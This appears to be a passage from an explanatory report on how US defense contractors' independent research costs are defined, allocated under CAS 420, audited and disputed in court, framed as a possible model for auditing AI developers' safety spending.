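# Defense contractors' independent research and development: cost rules, reporting and audit, and whether they offer a model for verifying AI safety spending

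## How the Pentagon pays for research that contractors choose themselves

Independent research and development (IR&D) is research that a company chooses and carries out without a grant or a contract that requires it. American defense contractors do a great deal of it, and federal rules let them recover part of the cost by adding a share to the bills for their government contracts. The Pentagon pays for this research roughly as it pays for a contractor's accountants and lawyers, as a general cost of doing business, and does not choose the projects or fund them directly. In return, the contractor has to keep its books by federal rules and open them to government auditors.

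Versions of this arrangement go back about 80 years. *Defense Science and Technology* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, lists products such as the gallium nitride circuits in Raytheon's latest radars, a Northrop Grumman anti-radiation missile, and compact L3Harris antennas for small satellites. The Pentagon is often a contractor's main or only customer, so the contractor has its own reasons to guess what the Pentagon will want next. Since September 2025, the department has also used the name Department of War, a secondary designation under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

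The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rulebook for federal purchasing, defines IR&D in section 31.205-18, *Independent research and development and bid and proposal costs* (2026). The definition includes development and studies of possible new systems as well as basic and applied research. Development covers the design, prototyping and testing of a new product or an improvement to an old one, so a better version of a radio already on sale can qualify. The same section covers bid and proposal (B&P) costs, which are what a firm spends on preparing, submitting and supporting offers for contracts it may never win. The rules and many of the statistics group IR&D with B&P, which makes it hard to tell how much went to research alone.

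### Three ways to fund the same work

The design of a new antenna at a defense company could be funded in three ways. The Pentagon might order the work under a research contract, which states the objectives and draws on the department's research budget. The company might instead spend its own capital and hope to earn the money back through higher profit margins. GAO found that the defense firms that do this are mostly ones with commercial divisions. Or the company might book the work as independent research and development (IR&D), in which case it chooses the project as freely as if it were spending its own capital, but the government bears part of the cost.

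The technical work can be identical in all three, but the accounting and the amount charged to the government differ, so a firm has to classify each piece of work correctly.

Contractors spread the cost of IR&D over their contracts, so the Pentagon pays for it through whatever it buys, using other appropriations as well as the research budget. A contract for spare parts, for example, can include a small amount for research. No single budget line therefore shows what the Pentagon pays for IR&D.

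### Why the refund is partial

A direct cost belongs to one contract: the steel in a particular ship, the hours of the welders who build it. An indirect cost serves several contracts at once, as the payroll office does. The contractor gathers indirect costs into a *cost pool* and shares the pool among its contracts in proportion to some measure of activity, the *allocation base*:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{cost pool}}{\text{allocation base}}, \qquad \text{contract's share} = \text{rate} \times \text{contract's part of the base}$$

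Contractors normally allocate IR&D costs to contracts using the same base as general and administrative (G&A) expense, the cost of running a business unit as a whole. For example, a division might spend $40 million on its own research in a year when its other costs, excluding G&A, total $800 million. If that $800 million is the base, the rate is 5 percent, and the division adds five cents of research cost to each contract for every dollar of the contract's costs in the base.

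Whether the Pentagon pays those five cents depends on the contract. A cost-type contract pays the costs that the contractor actually incurs, within limits. The contractor owes only its best efforts in return, and it must have an adequate accounting system, as Forvis Mazars' *Cost Reimbursement Contracting* (2024), a set of training slides from an accounting firm, points out. A fixed-price contract pays an agreed price whatever the work turns out to cost. It suits mature technology and proven processes, and generally does not suit research. Suppose the invented division has both kinds, and commercial customers too:

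| The division's work | Part of the base | Research cost it carries | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon cost-type contracts | $320 million | $16 million | The Pentagon, at actual cost |
| Pentagon fixed-price contracts | $240 million | $12 million | The Pentagon, so far as the agreed prices cover it |
| Commercial sales | $240 million | $12 million | Other customers, or the company |

The middle row is more complicated because it depends on a forecast. Contractors and the government negotiate forward pricing rates, which are forecasts of indirect costs, including planned research. Contractors then use those rates to price their offers. If the division had forecast a rate of 4 percent, its fixed prices would include $9.6 million for research, and the company would absorb the other $2.4 million. If it had forecast too high a rate, it would normally keep the difference.

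On these numbers, the Pentagon covers $25.6 million of the $40 million. GAO explains that this share depends on how much of the contractor's business comes from the Pentagon and on the indirect rates the two sides negotiate. The share has little to do with the merit of the research.

A contractor recovers less of an additional dollar of research spending than of the average dollar. Suppose the division adds $10 million of projects in the middle of the year. The rate rises to 6.25 percent and the division recovers another $4 million through its cost-type contracts, but the fixed prices it has already signed do not change. The company bears the remaining $6 million unless the higher spending continues and is included in later prices. The Pentagon therefore reimburses only part of IR&D, despite the common shorthand that it "reimburses" IR&D, and its share of additional spending can be well under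 half.

The Pentagon's share of research costs also depends on the base a contractor uses to allocate them. In the 1970s contractors used sales, cost of sales, direct labor dollars, hours or headcount, according to the official preamble to the federal standard, which is available in GovCWiki's *Cost Accounting Standard 420*. A division whose Pentagon work needed many workers and little material would have charged the Pentagon more for the same research under a headcount base than under a cost base.

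A cost must also pass three tests before the government will pay any of it:

- It must be *allowable*, meaning that the rules permit it.
- It must be *allocable*, meaning that the contractor can fairly assign it to the contract, usually because the contract caused the cost or benefits from it.
- It must be *reasonable*, meaning no more than a prudent business would pay.

The FAR makes IR&D and B&P costs allowable as indirect expenses to the extent that they are allocable and reasonable, with some exceptions. Research costs from earlier accounting periods are generally unallowable, so a firm cannot defer them in years with little work and charge them to later Pentagon contracts. This rule has a narrow exception for a specific product that a firm developed at its own risk. A project's costs can be allowable even if the project fails completely.

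### The rulebooks and the offices

A board in the White House budget office issues the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS), which govern how contractors measure their costs, assign them to accounting periods and allocate them to contracts. One of them, CAS 420, covers IR&D and B&P and requires contractors to accumulate those costs by project. The FAR sets the rules for federal purchasing, including which costs the government will pay. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) adds the Pentagon's own rules, including a requirement that larger contractors report their research projects.

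The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits contractors' proposed and incurred costs and advises the officials who make the decisions. Its *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025) lists 3,956 staff in about 220 offices, roughly 130 of which share a site with a contractor. The agency oversees some 9,000 contractors.

The auditors generally cannot disallow a cost. That power belongs to the administrative contracting officer, who negotiates a contractor's rates and decides what to do about the costs that auditors question. Most of these officers work for the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), which administers contracts after the Pentagon has signed them and employs technical specialists who can analyze a contractor's proposed research costs. The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC) runs the database in which contractors list their projects.

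The process is slow. The contractor and the contracting officer first agree on forward rates, and the contractor then does the year's work. Within six months of the end of its fiscal year, the contractor files a claim for its actual spending, and auditors then examine the claim.

The current administration wants to replace much of this system. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, from November 2025, calls for moving from the CAS to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the rules behind ordinary companies' financial statements. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg followed with a memorandum in September 2026. Edwards's *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers* (2026) reports that the memo directs the department to make that move at every tier of the supply chain, to rely first on the independent audits that companies already undergo, and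 to keep government audits for high-risk work. Its deadlines run from seven to 180 days. In Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026), former Pentagon official David Berteau called the memo a huge step but expected it to take a long time to show up in contracts.

GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards* (December 3, 2026) describes GAAP as a way for firms to recognize and measure costs in their financial statements, and the CAS as helping to ensure that contractors allocate costs to government contracts appropriately. A reimbursement system has to settle which customer should pay for which part of a company's research. Financial statements can show the total spent on research, but not how to divide it among customers.

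So far the CAS Board has kept CAS 420, the standard for research costs. In July 2026 it rescinded two other standards entirely and most of two more (Smith 2026, *CAS Board Finalizes Rule Aligning 4 Cost Accounting Standards With GAAP*). It has also raised the contract values at which the standards start to apply, from $7.5 million to $35 million (Reynolds, *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*), effective October 1, 2026. Many contracts will no longer be subject to the CAS, but this may matter less for research costs, because the FAR text effective in March 2026 applies nearly all of CAS 420 even to contracts that the CAS do not cover. A contractor below the new threshold can therefore still be required to keep records for each research project.

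### How much money is involved

In 1978 the government reimbursed about $1.2 billion for IR&D and B&P to the 90 companies large enough to have advance agreements on these costs, according to the preamble on GovCWiki. By 2020 GAO put the Pentagon's reimbursements for IR&D alone at about $4 billion to $5 billion a year. They had grown by an average of about 12 percent a year from 2014 to 2018, compared with about 5 percent for the Pentagon's own science and technology budget. Four years of growth at 12 percent adds more than half, so the range is only approximate. In fiscal 2023, contractors' submissions to the Defense Contract Audit Agency contained $7.87 billion of allowable IR&D and $4.11 billion of B&P.

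The steep rise across those three figures means very little because they aren't measured the same way. The 1978 figure is in 1978 dollars, and consumer prices have more than quadrupled since. It also combines research with bid and proposal (B&P) costs, and it covers 90 firms. GAO's figure excludes B&P and counts only what the Pentagon reimbursed.

The fiscal 2023 figure of $7.87 billion measures the costs contractors incurred. It tends to overstate what the Pentagon paid because it includes costs borne by commercial customers and costs that fixed prices may not have covered. It also tends to understate the Pentagon's payments because it includes only firms that itemized these costs in their yearly submissions. The published total doesn't show which error is larger. Dividing GAO's $4 billion to $5 billion by this figure gives between half and two-thirds, but that ratio is worthless as an estimate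 of the share of contractors' research costs the Pentagon refunds, because the two figures cover different years and different firms.

IR&D runs to billions of dollars a year but is a small share of contractors' indirect costs. As a rough guide, it made up 5.4 percent of all indirect costs in the fiscal 2023 submissions, and B&P made up another 2.8 percent. Those percentages imply total indirect costs of about $146 billion, and the auditors who review research have to review the rest of that sum too.

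AI developers also choose their own safety work, and some state how much of their budget, staff time or computing power goes to it. An outsider can check such a claim only if someone has defined what counts as safety work, the developer records its spending under that definition, and an independent party may inspect the records. There is no agreed accounting definition of AI safety spending.

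## Cost Accounting Standard 420: how project costs are recorded and allocated

CAS 420, in the federal code's *Part 9904—Cost Accounting Standards*, gives defense contractors a shared definition of their own research and a common way to record its cost, with seven worked illustrations. A contractor first adds up the cost of each research project and then divides the total among its contracts. The standard does not address whether the research is good or whether the Pentagon should want it.

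The CAS Board published the standard in September 1979. GAO had earlier studied whether uniform accounting rules for defense contracts were feasible, and had sorted reported problems in assigning costs under 23 headings. The heading that included IR&D and B&P had the most problems. According to the Board's preamble, reproduced on GovCWiki, its staff sent questionnaires to 65 defense contractors and 10 commercial companies, and visited more than 50 contractors. A research draft and two formal proposals drew 73, 63 and 46 responses. Several of the rules took their present form because contractors or the Pentagon persuaded the Board to drop alternatives.

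### Building up the cost of a project

Contractors must record these costs by individual project, keeping research separate from bids and proposals. One company that commented on the draft already did this but was certain that some small contractors had no system capable of it. The Board replied that every contractor its staff visited already recorded IR&D and B&P costs by project. The rule added little work for firms like those, but the Board didn't report how many of them were small, so its reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

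The standard does allow a contractor to combine individual efforts into one or a few projects when their costs are too small to be material. One of its illustrations is a business unit that prepares many bids, each at little cost, and records them all under one heading.

The standard does not define "project" and sets no dollar threshold for "material". A company testing five variants of an antenna could presumably record them as one project or as five. The choice matters a good deal to anyone using the ledger to find out what the money was for. Within one business unit, it doesn't change what the Pentagon pays, because the costs go into the same pool either way.

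A contractor charges a cost directly to a project if it would charge that cost directly to a contract in like circumstances. A companion standard, CAS 402, requires that costs incurred for the same purpose in like circumstances be either always direct or always indirect. This guards against double counting. If a contractor normally puts all staff travel in an overhead pool but bills one new contract directly for its engineers' trips, that contract is charged for its own travel and for a share of everybody else's. CAS 402 permits the change only if the contractor stops charging the same kind of travel to its other covered government contracts through the pool. The Disclosure Statement, in which a contractor describes its practices to the government, largely determines which costs count as having the same purpose.

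In the first illustration in CAS 420, an engineering department that has always put typing in its overhead pool assigns several typists full time to one big proposal and charges their hours directly to it. The standard forbids this, even though the typists are working on nothing else, because the department never charges typing directly to a contract. Without this rule, a contractor could raise or lower the recorded cost of its research projects at will by moving support staff in and out of them.

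Take an invented antenna project in an invented *segment*, which is a division of a larger company. The engineers' labor costs $4 million. The segment adds overhead, such as supervision and laboratory space, at 75 percent of labor, and the project uses $1 million of materials. In millions of dollars:

$$4 + (0.75 \times 4) + 1 = 8$$

According to the preamble, the segment doesn't have to post the $3 million of overhead to this project if the later steps would give the same results without it. So even a ledger that complies with the standard may show only a project's direct costs.

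A contract would also bear a share of G&A expense, but a research project does not. An early draft of the standard did allocate G&A to projects. One commentator supported this, arguing that accounting for research by project in effect treats each project as a *final cost objective*, meaning a final point, such as a contract, at which costs are accumulated, and that final cost objectives bear G&A. Many other commentators replied that research, like management, benefits a business unit generally, so it made no sense to allocate one general cost to another. The Board agreed with them and dropped the allocation.

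Counting G&A as part of a research project's cost does not by itself change the total charged to the segment's contracts. If G&A ran at 10 percent of cost, adding it would raise the antenna project's recorded cost to $8.8 million, but the extra $0.8 million would move from the G&A pool to the research pool and reach the same contracts by the same formula. In 1979 the choice could still affect how much contractors recovered, because they negotiated ceilings on research and bidding costs, and any G&A included in those costs used up part of the ceiling. The current FAR section sets no such ceiling. Today the rule mainly keeps the figures comparable, since two companies doing identical research would report different amounts if only one of them counted G&A.

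### Spreading the pool over contracts

The segment then pools its project costs with any research costs passed down from the company's home office and allocates the total across its work. It must use the same allocation base that it uses for general and administrative (G&A) costs.

Before the standard, contractors chose their own base for allocating research costs. The Board counted eight bases in their disclosure statements, including modified versions of cost of sales and of *cost input*, which is roughly everything a unit spends on producing goods and services except general and administrative (G&A) costs. The Board first proposed that all contractors use total cost input. Most commentators objected and asked to use their own G&A base, arguing that research and G&A relate to contracts in much the same way, and the Board accepted this. As a result, allocation is consistent within each business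 unit but somewhat less so between companies, although another standard, CAS 410, limits what a G&A base can be.

The Board had proposed a more precise method, which was to allocate research costs by product line so that buyers of radars would pay for radar research and buyers of trucks would not. The Pentagon might have gained from this but helped defeat it. It had tried product lines under its own purchasing rules before 1970, which led to "endless arguments with contractors" about where one line stopped and the next began. The two sides usually settled by defining a product line so broadly that it covered all the work in the plant. The Board's staff asked several commentators about using the Federal Trade Commission's definition instead, but its product lines spanned several segments of a company, and none of the commentators thought it would work.

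The Board abandoned product lines as the basis for allocation, so a contractor can charge radar research to a truck parts contract at the same rate as to a radar contract. This is less accurate about which contracts benefit from the research, but it is much easier to check, because an auditor needs only the size of the cost pool and the allocation base and doesn't have to judge what the research was for.

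Suppose the antenna project belongs to a research pool of $40 million and the segment's G&A base is $1 billion, which makes the rate 4 percent. Cost-type defense work makes up $500 million of the base and bears $20 million of the research cost. Fixed-price defense work of $200 million bears $8 million, and commercial work of $300 million bears $12 million.

"Bears" here refers to how costs are allocated in the accounts, and only the $20 million is billed directly. The Pentagon pays the $8 million only to the extent that the agreed fixed prices cover it, and commercial customers or the company's owners pay the $12 million.

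When the two sides negotiate a fixed price from cost estimates, another companion standard, CAS 401, helps prevent misleading estimates by requiring the contractor to estimate costs in its proposal the same way it later records them. If competition sets the price, the government may never examine the research rate.

A uniform rate can be unfair to a particular contract, so CAS 420 allows exceptions. If a contract benefits from the research significantly more or less than its share of the base implies, the government and the contractor may agree on a special allocation. They then remove the agreed amount from the pool and the contract from the base, and spread the rest of the pool over the remaining base.

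Suppose $200 million of the segment's cost-type work is a repeat order for an old product, and both sides agree that the research does not benefit it. The pool stays at $40 million, but the base shrinks to $800 million and the rate rises to 5 percent. The remaining cost-type work now bears $15 million instead of $20 million, while fixed-price defense work bears $10 million and commercial work bears $15 million. The contractor would have little reason to volunteer for this, because it loses $5 million of assured reimbursement and can hope to recover it only through prices that may already be fixed. If a contract instead benefited unusually heavily from the research, the government would be the reluctant party. Since both sides have to sign, special allocations are probably fairly rare, though the standard does not limit them.

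### Research that serves more than one segment

Large contractors have many segments with different mixes of customers, so it matters a great deal which segment's pool a project's costs go into. CAS 420 assigns the costs to the segments that benefit from the project. If more than one segment benefits, the segment doing the work transfers the cost, excluding G&A, to the home office, which divides it among them. The standard lets the company charge the other segments directly, without going through the home office's books, as long as the result isn't substantially different.

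When the home office can identify a project with particular segments, only those segments pay for it. In one illustration, three of a company's ten segments benefit from certain projects, so the company splits the cost among those three according to benefit. The company allocates the cost of other home office projects to all segments, using the same base as for its residual home office expenses, which are the costs left over once it has assigned everything it can. Special allocations are also possible. In another illustration, a company and its contracting officer agree that one segment neither causes nor benefits from home office research, so the company leaves that segment's figures out of the base.

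Now move the $8 million antenna project. Suppose first that it proves useful to the whole company, and that the original segment accounts for a quarter of the company's base. The segment sends $8 million up to the home office and gets $2 million back. Alternatively, suppose another segment takes the project over completely, staff included. Leaving overhead rates unchanged, the original segment's books look like this:

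| What happens to the project | Pool | Rate | Cost-type defense work | Fixed-price defense work | Commercial work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in the segment | $40 million | 4% | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| The whole company shares it | $34 million | 3.4% | $17 million | $6.8 million | $10.2 million |
| Another segment takes it over | $32 million | 3.2% | $16 million | $6.4 million | $9.6 million |

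If another segment takes the project, the Pentagon's reimbursement on the original segment's cost-type contracts falls by $4 million. The cost allocated to fixed-price defense work falls by $1.6 million, and the company keeps that saving on any contracts it has already signed with prices based on the 4 percent rate. The cost allocated to commercial work falls by $2.4 million, which raises the company's margin there unless it cuts its prices.

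The $8 million is now in the other segment's pool. If that segment does only cost-type work for the Pentagon, the Pentagon reimburses the full $8 million there, having saved only $4 million in the first segment. If the other segment sells only to commercial customers, the Pentagon reimburses none of it, even though the research and the engineers are the same.

In the 1970s, a commentator raised this problem with the Board and proposed that companies pool all their research at the home office and spread the cost over the entire business. That would discourage "frivolous IR&D projects or projects of questionable military relevance" in divisions where the government would otherwise pay for most of them. In the example, moving the antenna project would be pointless because each segment's share would be the same wherever the work took place.

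The Board rejected the idea as a general rule. Its staff had often found research that clearly benefited one segment or a few, and spreading the cost of that research over the whole company would charge customers who had nothing to do with it. This is a fair point about accuracy, but it doesn't really address the worry about incentives. Allocating costs by benefit stops a contractor from charging research to whichever segment is most heavily reimbursed only if someone outside the company can tell which segment benefits, and with early-stage research the company itself may not know yet.

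Project costs do include G&A when one segment works on another's research project and the work is not part of its own research plan. A segment that runs tests for a sister segment, for example, treats the job like a customer order, adds G&A, and charges the sister segment directly. Many contractors disliked this because a given research allowance would buy less research and the total might exceed the negotiated ceiling. The Board acknowledged both effects but held that they had no bearing on how to account for the work.

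Whether a segment adds G&A to its research work depends on whose project it is. Under an early version of the standard, the test was whether the performing segment "has an interest" in the project, but commentators objected that nobody could apply this test objectively. Under the final text, the test is whether the work is part of one of the performing segment's own IR&D or B&P projects, which makes the company's written research plan important. In one illustration, a research segment performs outside research contracts, helps with other segments' projects, and runs projects for the company as a whole. It adds G&A when it helps another segment but not when it works for the whole company, even though the same scientists might do both in the same week.

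Some commentators wanted central research laboratories to have their own rule and to add general and administrative (G&A) expenses to all their projects. Others, including an industry association, wanted the laboratories to follow the same rule as every other segment. The Board rejected a separate rule because it could see no criterion for distinguishing some research costs from others.

### Keeping costs in the year they arise

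A contractor must charge bid and proposal costs to the accounting period in which it incurs them, with no exceptions. The same rule applies to IR&D costs, except where other laws or regulations permit different treatment.

The exception for IR&D is what remains of a more ambitious plan. A company that spends five years developing a product and then sells it for ten years might reasonably want to spread the development cost over the sales. The Board had drafted criteria for letting contractors defer costs in this way. Most commentators supported the idea, provided that each contractor could decide for itself when to defer. The Board rejected this condition because optional deferral would undo the uniformity that Congress had set it up to provide.

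Other commentators said that deferral would conflict with the rules for published accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes GAAP, had already issued Statement No. 2, under which companies charge research and development costs to the current period. One commentator added that his company would not defer such costs even if the standard allowed it. The CAS Board answered that Statement No. 2 did not decide the matter because FASB was concerned with external financial reporting, not contract costing.

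The Board had insisted on its independence from FASB but ended up close to FASB's position. Many commentators criticized its criteria for deferring costs, but none could supply better ones that were objective enough. The Board promised more research, left the existing regulations in force for the time being, and did not write its own deferral rule into CAS 420.

Section 31.205-18 of the FAR now fills the gap, with a narrow exception for a product that a contractor developed at its own risk. The contractor must be able to identify the total cost and prorate it reasonably over the product's sales. While it was spending the money, it must have had no government business, or have charged research to government contracts only by prorating the cost of particular products over their sales. It also cannot currently be charging research to government work in any other way. These conditions exclude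 an established contractor that spreads its research over its contracts every year, though a company new to defense might meet them.

### Contractors without full coverage

A contract can have full, modified or no CAS coverage. Under full coverage all of the standards may apply, and under modified coverage only a few do. CAS 420 applies only under full coverage, but the FAR extends most of it to all other contractors who charge the government under the FAR's cost principles.

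It does this by incorporating the standard but exempting contracts with modified coverage or none from two of its paragraphs. One sets the base for allocating home-office research costs that can't be identified with a particular segment, and the other sets the base for allocating a business unit's own pool. The rest of the standard still applies, so the contractor must identify its projects, charge costs to them as it would to a contract, exclude G&A, and assign the costs to the right year.

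The FAR replaces the two paragraphs with a shorter rule. Research costs are allocated on the same base as the G&A of the *profit center* that incurs them, which is the equivalent of the segment here. If the research clearly benefits other profit centers or the whole company, its costs go through their G&A or through corporate G&A. If the result is inequitable, the contracting officer may approve a different base. For the invented segment, $40 million over a G&A base of $1,000 million is 4 percent under either set of rules. The main omission from the FAR rule is the detailed procedure for special allocations, which allows a single contract to be removed from the base while everything else stays in it.

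While a contractor holds a contract that requires compliance with CAS 420, the whole standard also applies to any smaller contract it wins. Without that provision, the contractor might have to allocate the same research pool in two different ways at once.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The CAS Board has revised other standards but left the wording of CAS 420 unchanged. Its July 2026 rule eliminated 68 of the 72 requirements in four other standards, by ExecutiveGov's count. In September the Board announced two more rules, one on CAS 407, the standard for materials and labor, and one on coverage (*Cost Accounting Standards Board Issues Two New Final Rules*, 2026). PolicyRisk's *Cost Board Plans Meetings to Simplify Gov Contract Rules* listed CAS 407, CAS 415 on deferred compensation and CAS 416 on insurance among the standards still awaiting alignment with GAAP, but did not list CAS 420.

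The July rule affects research projects indirectly. The antenna project's $3 million of overhead probably includes paid leave for laboratory staff and depreciation on their equipment. Contractors used to measure those items under CAS 408 and CAS 409, two of the affected standards, and now measure them mostly under GAAP. Crowell & Moring's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, and 411* (2026) reports that the Board expects few contractors to need new accounting practices as a result, so the effect on project costs is likely to be slight.

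The Cost Accounting Standards Board's attitude to financial-reporting rules has changed considerably since 1979. When it proposed the withdrawals in 2025, it reasoned that many CAS requirements were more than 50 years old and that GAAP could now reasonably replace those it overlapped with. According to the Board's *Practitioner Album for Final Rule on Conformance of CAS to GAAP*, the test is whether GAAP has a comparable requirement that protects the government's interest and promotes uniformity and consistency.

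Most of CAS 420 would probably survive that test. GAAP has an obvious counterpart to the rule on charging research to the current year, but none to the rules that allocate a project's cost to segments and then to particular contracts. GAAP's treatment of research is not about to change, either. In May 2026 FASB voted against taking up a project to modernize its guidance on research and development, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reported.

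The September rule on coverage, the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), doubles the threshold for full coverage to $100 million. The Board estimates that this change would have cut the number of fully covered entities from 773 to 564 over fiscal years 2020 to 2024. A contractor that drops to modified coverage follows the FAR's shorter rule instead of Standard 420's two paragraphs on allocation. It can switch its existing contracts to modified coverage only if it has no unresolved violations of the standards.

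That leaves the FAR, which is also being revised. In 2025 the government replaced each part with interim text, and formal rulemaking began in 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *FAR Council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*). In June, the White House budget office announced the first of three releases of proposed rules (OMB, 2026). Schwabe's *Part 31—Contract Cost Principles and Procedures* (2025), a law firm's marked-up comparison of the old and interim texts, shows that the interim part on contract costs keeps its section on IR&D and B&P and changes only the punctuation and capitalization of the general definition of IR&D.

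Congress has made a larger change for some firms. According to PubKGroup's *A Sweeping NDAA Change Could Strip Away Decades of Cost Rules*, a new defense law exempts "nontraditional" defense contractors from the FAR's cost principles. Section 31.205-18 is one of those principles, so CAS 420 would not require an exempt firm with no fully covered contract to record its research by project.

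## Disputes over what counts as independent research

The FAR and CAS 420 both exclude from IR&D any work "required in the performance of a contract", which a contractor normally has to charge to the contract itself. Contractors and the government argued over the meaning of that phrase for almost 40 years, because a contractor can save a great deal of money by classifying a cost as IR&D.

Suppose a division agrees to build a prototype for a fixed price of $40 million, and the job ends up costing $50 million. If the division charges everything to the contract, it loses $10 million. If it books $10 million of the design work as IR&D, the contract breaks even on paper and the $10 million goes into the research pool. The division then recovers part of it through its cost-type Pentagon contracts:

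| | All costs charged to the contract | $10 million moved to IR&D, half of the division's work cost-type | $10 million moved to IR&D, nine-tenths cost-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed price | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Cost charged to the contract | $50 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Recovered through cost-type contracts | $0 | $5 million | $9 million |
| Company's loss | $10 million | $5 million | $1 million |

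The table ignores small changes in the allocation base. The company can shrink its loss further by building the higher research rate into later fixed prices. If the Pentagon is buying the prototype, it pays more than the price it negotiated. If the buyer is an airline or a shipping company, the Pentagon pays for part of another customer's purchase. A company that expects to shift costs this way can also afford to bid below cost.

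Whether work counts as IR&D affects rights to inventions as well as reimbursement. The government gets a permanent, royalty-free license to use an invention that a contractor conceives, or first gets working, while performing a government contract. IR&D counts as private expense (Hogan Lovells, 2006), so the government gets no such license even when it has reimbursed part of the cost.

### Where the wording came from

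Before 1971, the Pentagon's purchasing rules defined IR&D as research not sponsored by a contract, grant or other arrangement. The committee in charge of the rules proposed also excluding work done "in support of" a contract. Industry representatives objected that this was too broad. The committee agreed and changed the phrase to "required in performance of", explaining that any work a company must do to fulfill a contract is a cost of that contract.

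Industry then asked the committee to change the wording to "specifically required by contract provisions", and the committee refused. The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, asked the committee to exclude work "implicitly required" as well. A Pentagon representative argued against him, and the committee left the phrase unchanged. The CAS Board copied it into CAS 420 in 1979 without defining it. Circuit Judge Bryson recounts this history in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* (2010).

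Two main readings of the phrase developed. The narrow reading excludes only work that the contract specifically requires, while the broad reading also excludes work that the contract never mentions but the company must do to deliver. Contractors generally preferred the narrow reading and the government the broad one, although the government's position was not always consistent.

In 1974, GAO criticized Pratt & Whitney for charging the design of commercial aircraft engines to IR&D when it already had contracts to deliver the engines. The Navy accepted GAO's broad reading of the rule but defended the charges, saying the work went beyond what existing orders called for. GAO tried again in 1977 to have "implicitly required" written into the rule. Contractors said the term could cover almost anything, and the Pentagon sided with them. District Judge Ellis notes in *United States v. Newport News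 Shipbuilding, Inc.* (2003) that both agencies thought the definition needed clarifying, but no clarification came.

### The General Dynamics prosecution

In 1977 the Army wanted two companies to build competing prototypes of an anti-aircraft gun that could travel with its divisions, a program known as DIVAD. It estimated the cost at $60 million per company. Congress thought this too expensive, so the Army cut the figure to $39 million and in January 1978 signed identical contracts for that sum with General Dynamics and Ford Aerospace. Ford won the production contract in 1981 with its gun, the Sergeant York.

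DCAA, the Pentagon's audit agency, concluded in February 1984 that General Dynamics had charged about $3 million of its contract costs for 1979 and 1980 to IR&D, B&P and other indirect accounts. In December 1985 a grand jury indicted the company and four current or former executives for conspiracy and false statements. One executive, James Beggs, had since become head of NASA and had to resign. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Delays General Dynamics Fraud Trial*, the indictment alleged that the company had projected overruns of nearly $7 million in 1978 and $6 million in 1979 and recouped about $3.2 million by charging other accounts. Physics Today's *Beggs and General Dynamics cleared of fraud* puts the overbilling at $7.5 million, but the audit and the indictment both point to roughly $3 million.

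The two sides disagreed about what the contract required. The prosecutors read it as an ordinary fixed-price contract with mandatory specifications, under which the company had to do all the work needed to finish the prototype and cover any cost above $39 million out of its profit. But the contract was labeled "firm fixed price (best efforts)" and never defined best efforts. The defendants argued that the company had only promised to try. If so, the company could have stopped work without delivering a gun once it had spent the $39 million in good faith, and the contract arguably did not require any work it did after that.

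The Justice Department had heard this argument before the indictment and dismissed it as an afterthought. Freedom of Information Act requests then led the Army to find 114 boxes of documents it had not given the prosecutors, and these led to new witnesses. According to the witnesses' accounts in *Securities Laws Enforcement and Defense Contractors* (1988), a record of 1987 U.S. House hearings, Army officials had known all along that $39 million was too little. Several had expected the contractors to make up the difference from their own money, which the officials took to include IR&D and B&P. Asked about charging costs to IR&D and B&P, one contract specialist replied, "Why not?" The chairman of the Army's procurement committee said that officials had consciously avoided discussing what would happen when the money ran out.

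The Justice Department dropped the case in June 1987. Assistant Attorney General William Weld told Congress that the contract required only best efforts and that lower-level staff on both sides had reached an understanding that the company could charge some of the overrun to IR&D and B&P. Government experts had also concluded that the disputed work would have been legitimate IR&D or B&P without the contract. Bruce Chafin, who had investigated the case for a House subcommittee, doubted that the best-efforts clause turned the overrun into an indirect cost. He thought the Army's testimony had ruined the case because no jury would see the Army as the victim of charges it had expected.

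The case did not settle what the exclusion meant, because no court ruled on it. General Dynamics spent about $21 million on its defense, roughly seven times the alleged mischarging, and could bill much of that to the government because the prosecution had failed. The company later sued over the audit and at first won more than $25 million. An appeals court reversed that award in 1998, holding that the auditors' work was too closely tied to the Justice Department's discretionary decision to prosecute for the government to be liable, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

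### Newport News Shipbuilding's tankers

Newport News Shipbuilding builds and overhauls nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines. In the 1990s the Navy provided 85 to 99 percent of its yearly revenue, mostly under contracts whose price depended on the yard's costs, so the Navy paid for nearly everything the yard put in its research pool. During those years the company decided to return to commercial shipbuilding with a double-hulled oil tanker called the Double Eagle.

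In May 1994 the company signed a letter of intent to build four tankers for Eletson, a Greek shipping company, at $36 million each. An internal estimate from about that time put the cost at $59 million per ship, or about $38 million with a federal grant and every improvement the company could imagine. The estimate allowed 120,000 hours of engineering for the first ship. A budget from a year later allowed only 10,000, because the company was now charging most of the design work to IR&D. It did the same with five tankers for Van Ommeren Shipping, which wanted a faster ship that required considerable redesign.

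According to the government, the company charged 1.64 million hours of design and engineering to IR&D and only about 217,000 hours, or 12 percent of the total, directly to the tanker contracts. The dispute involved about $74 million.

The company said that it was designing a class of ships to sell to many customers, and that it charged the tanker contracts only for changes specific to each buyer. An outside adviser from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen later testified that he had given the company a three-part test. Work was "required" if the contract's statement of work included it, if the price covered it, or if the company had to deliver it. He reasoned that a tanker contract called for delivery of a ship, and that the design was only a means to that end. The government answered that the company could not deliver a ship without designing it.

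Ellis adopted the broad reading. He relied on the words "in the performance of", which he took to cover everything the company had to do to carry out the contract. He also worried that if only explicit requirements counted, a contractor and its commercial customer could leave the research out of their contract and have the Pentagon pay for it.

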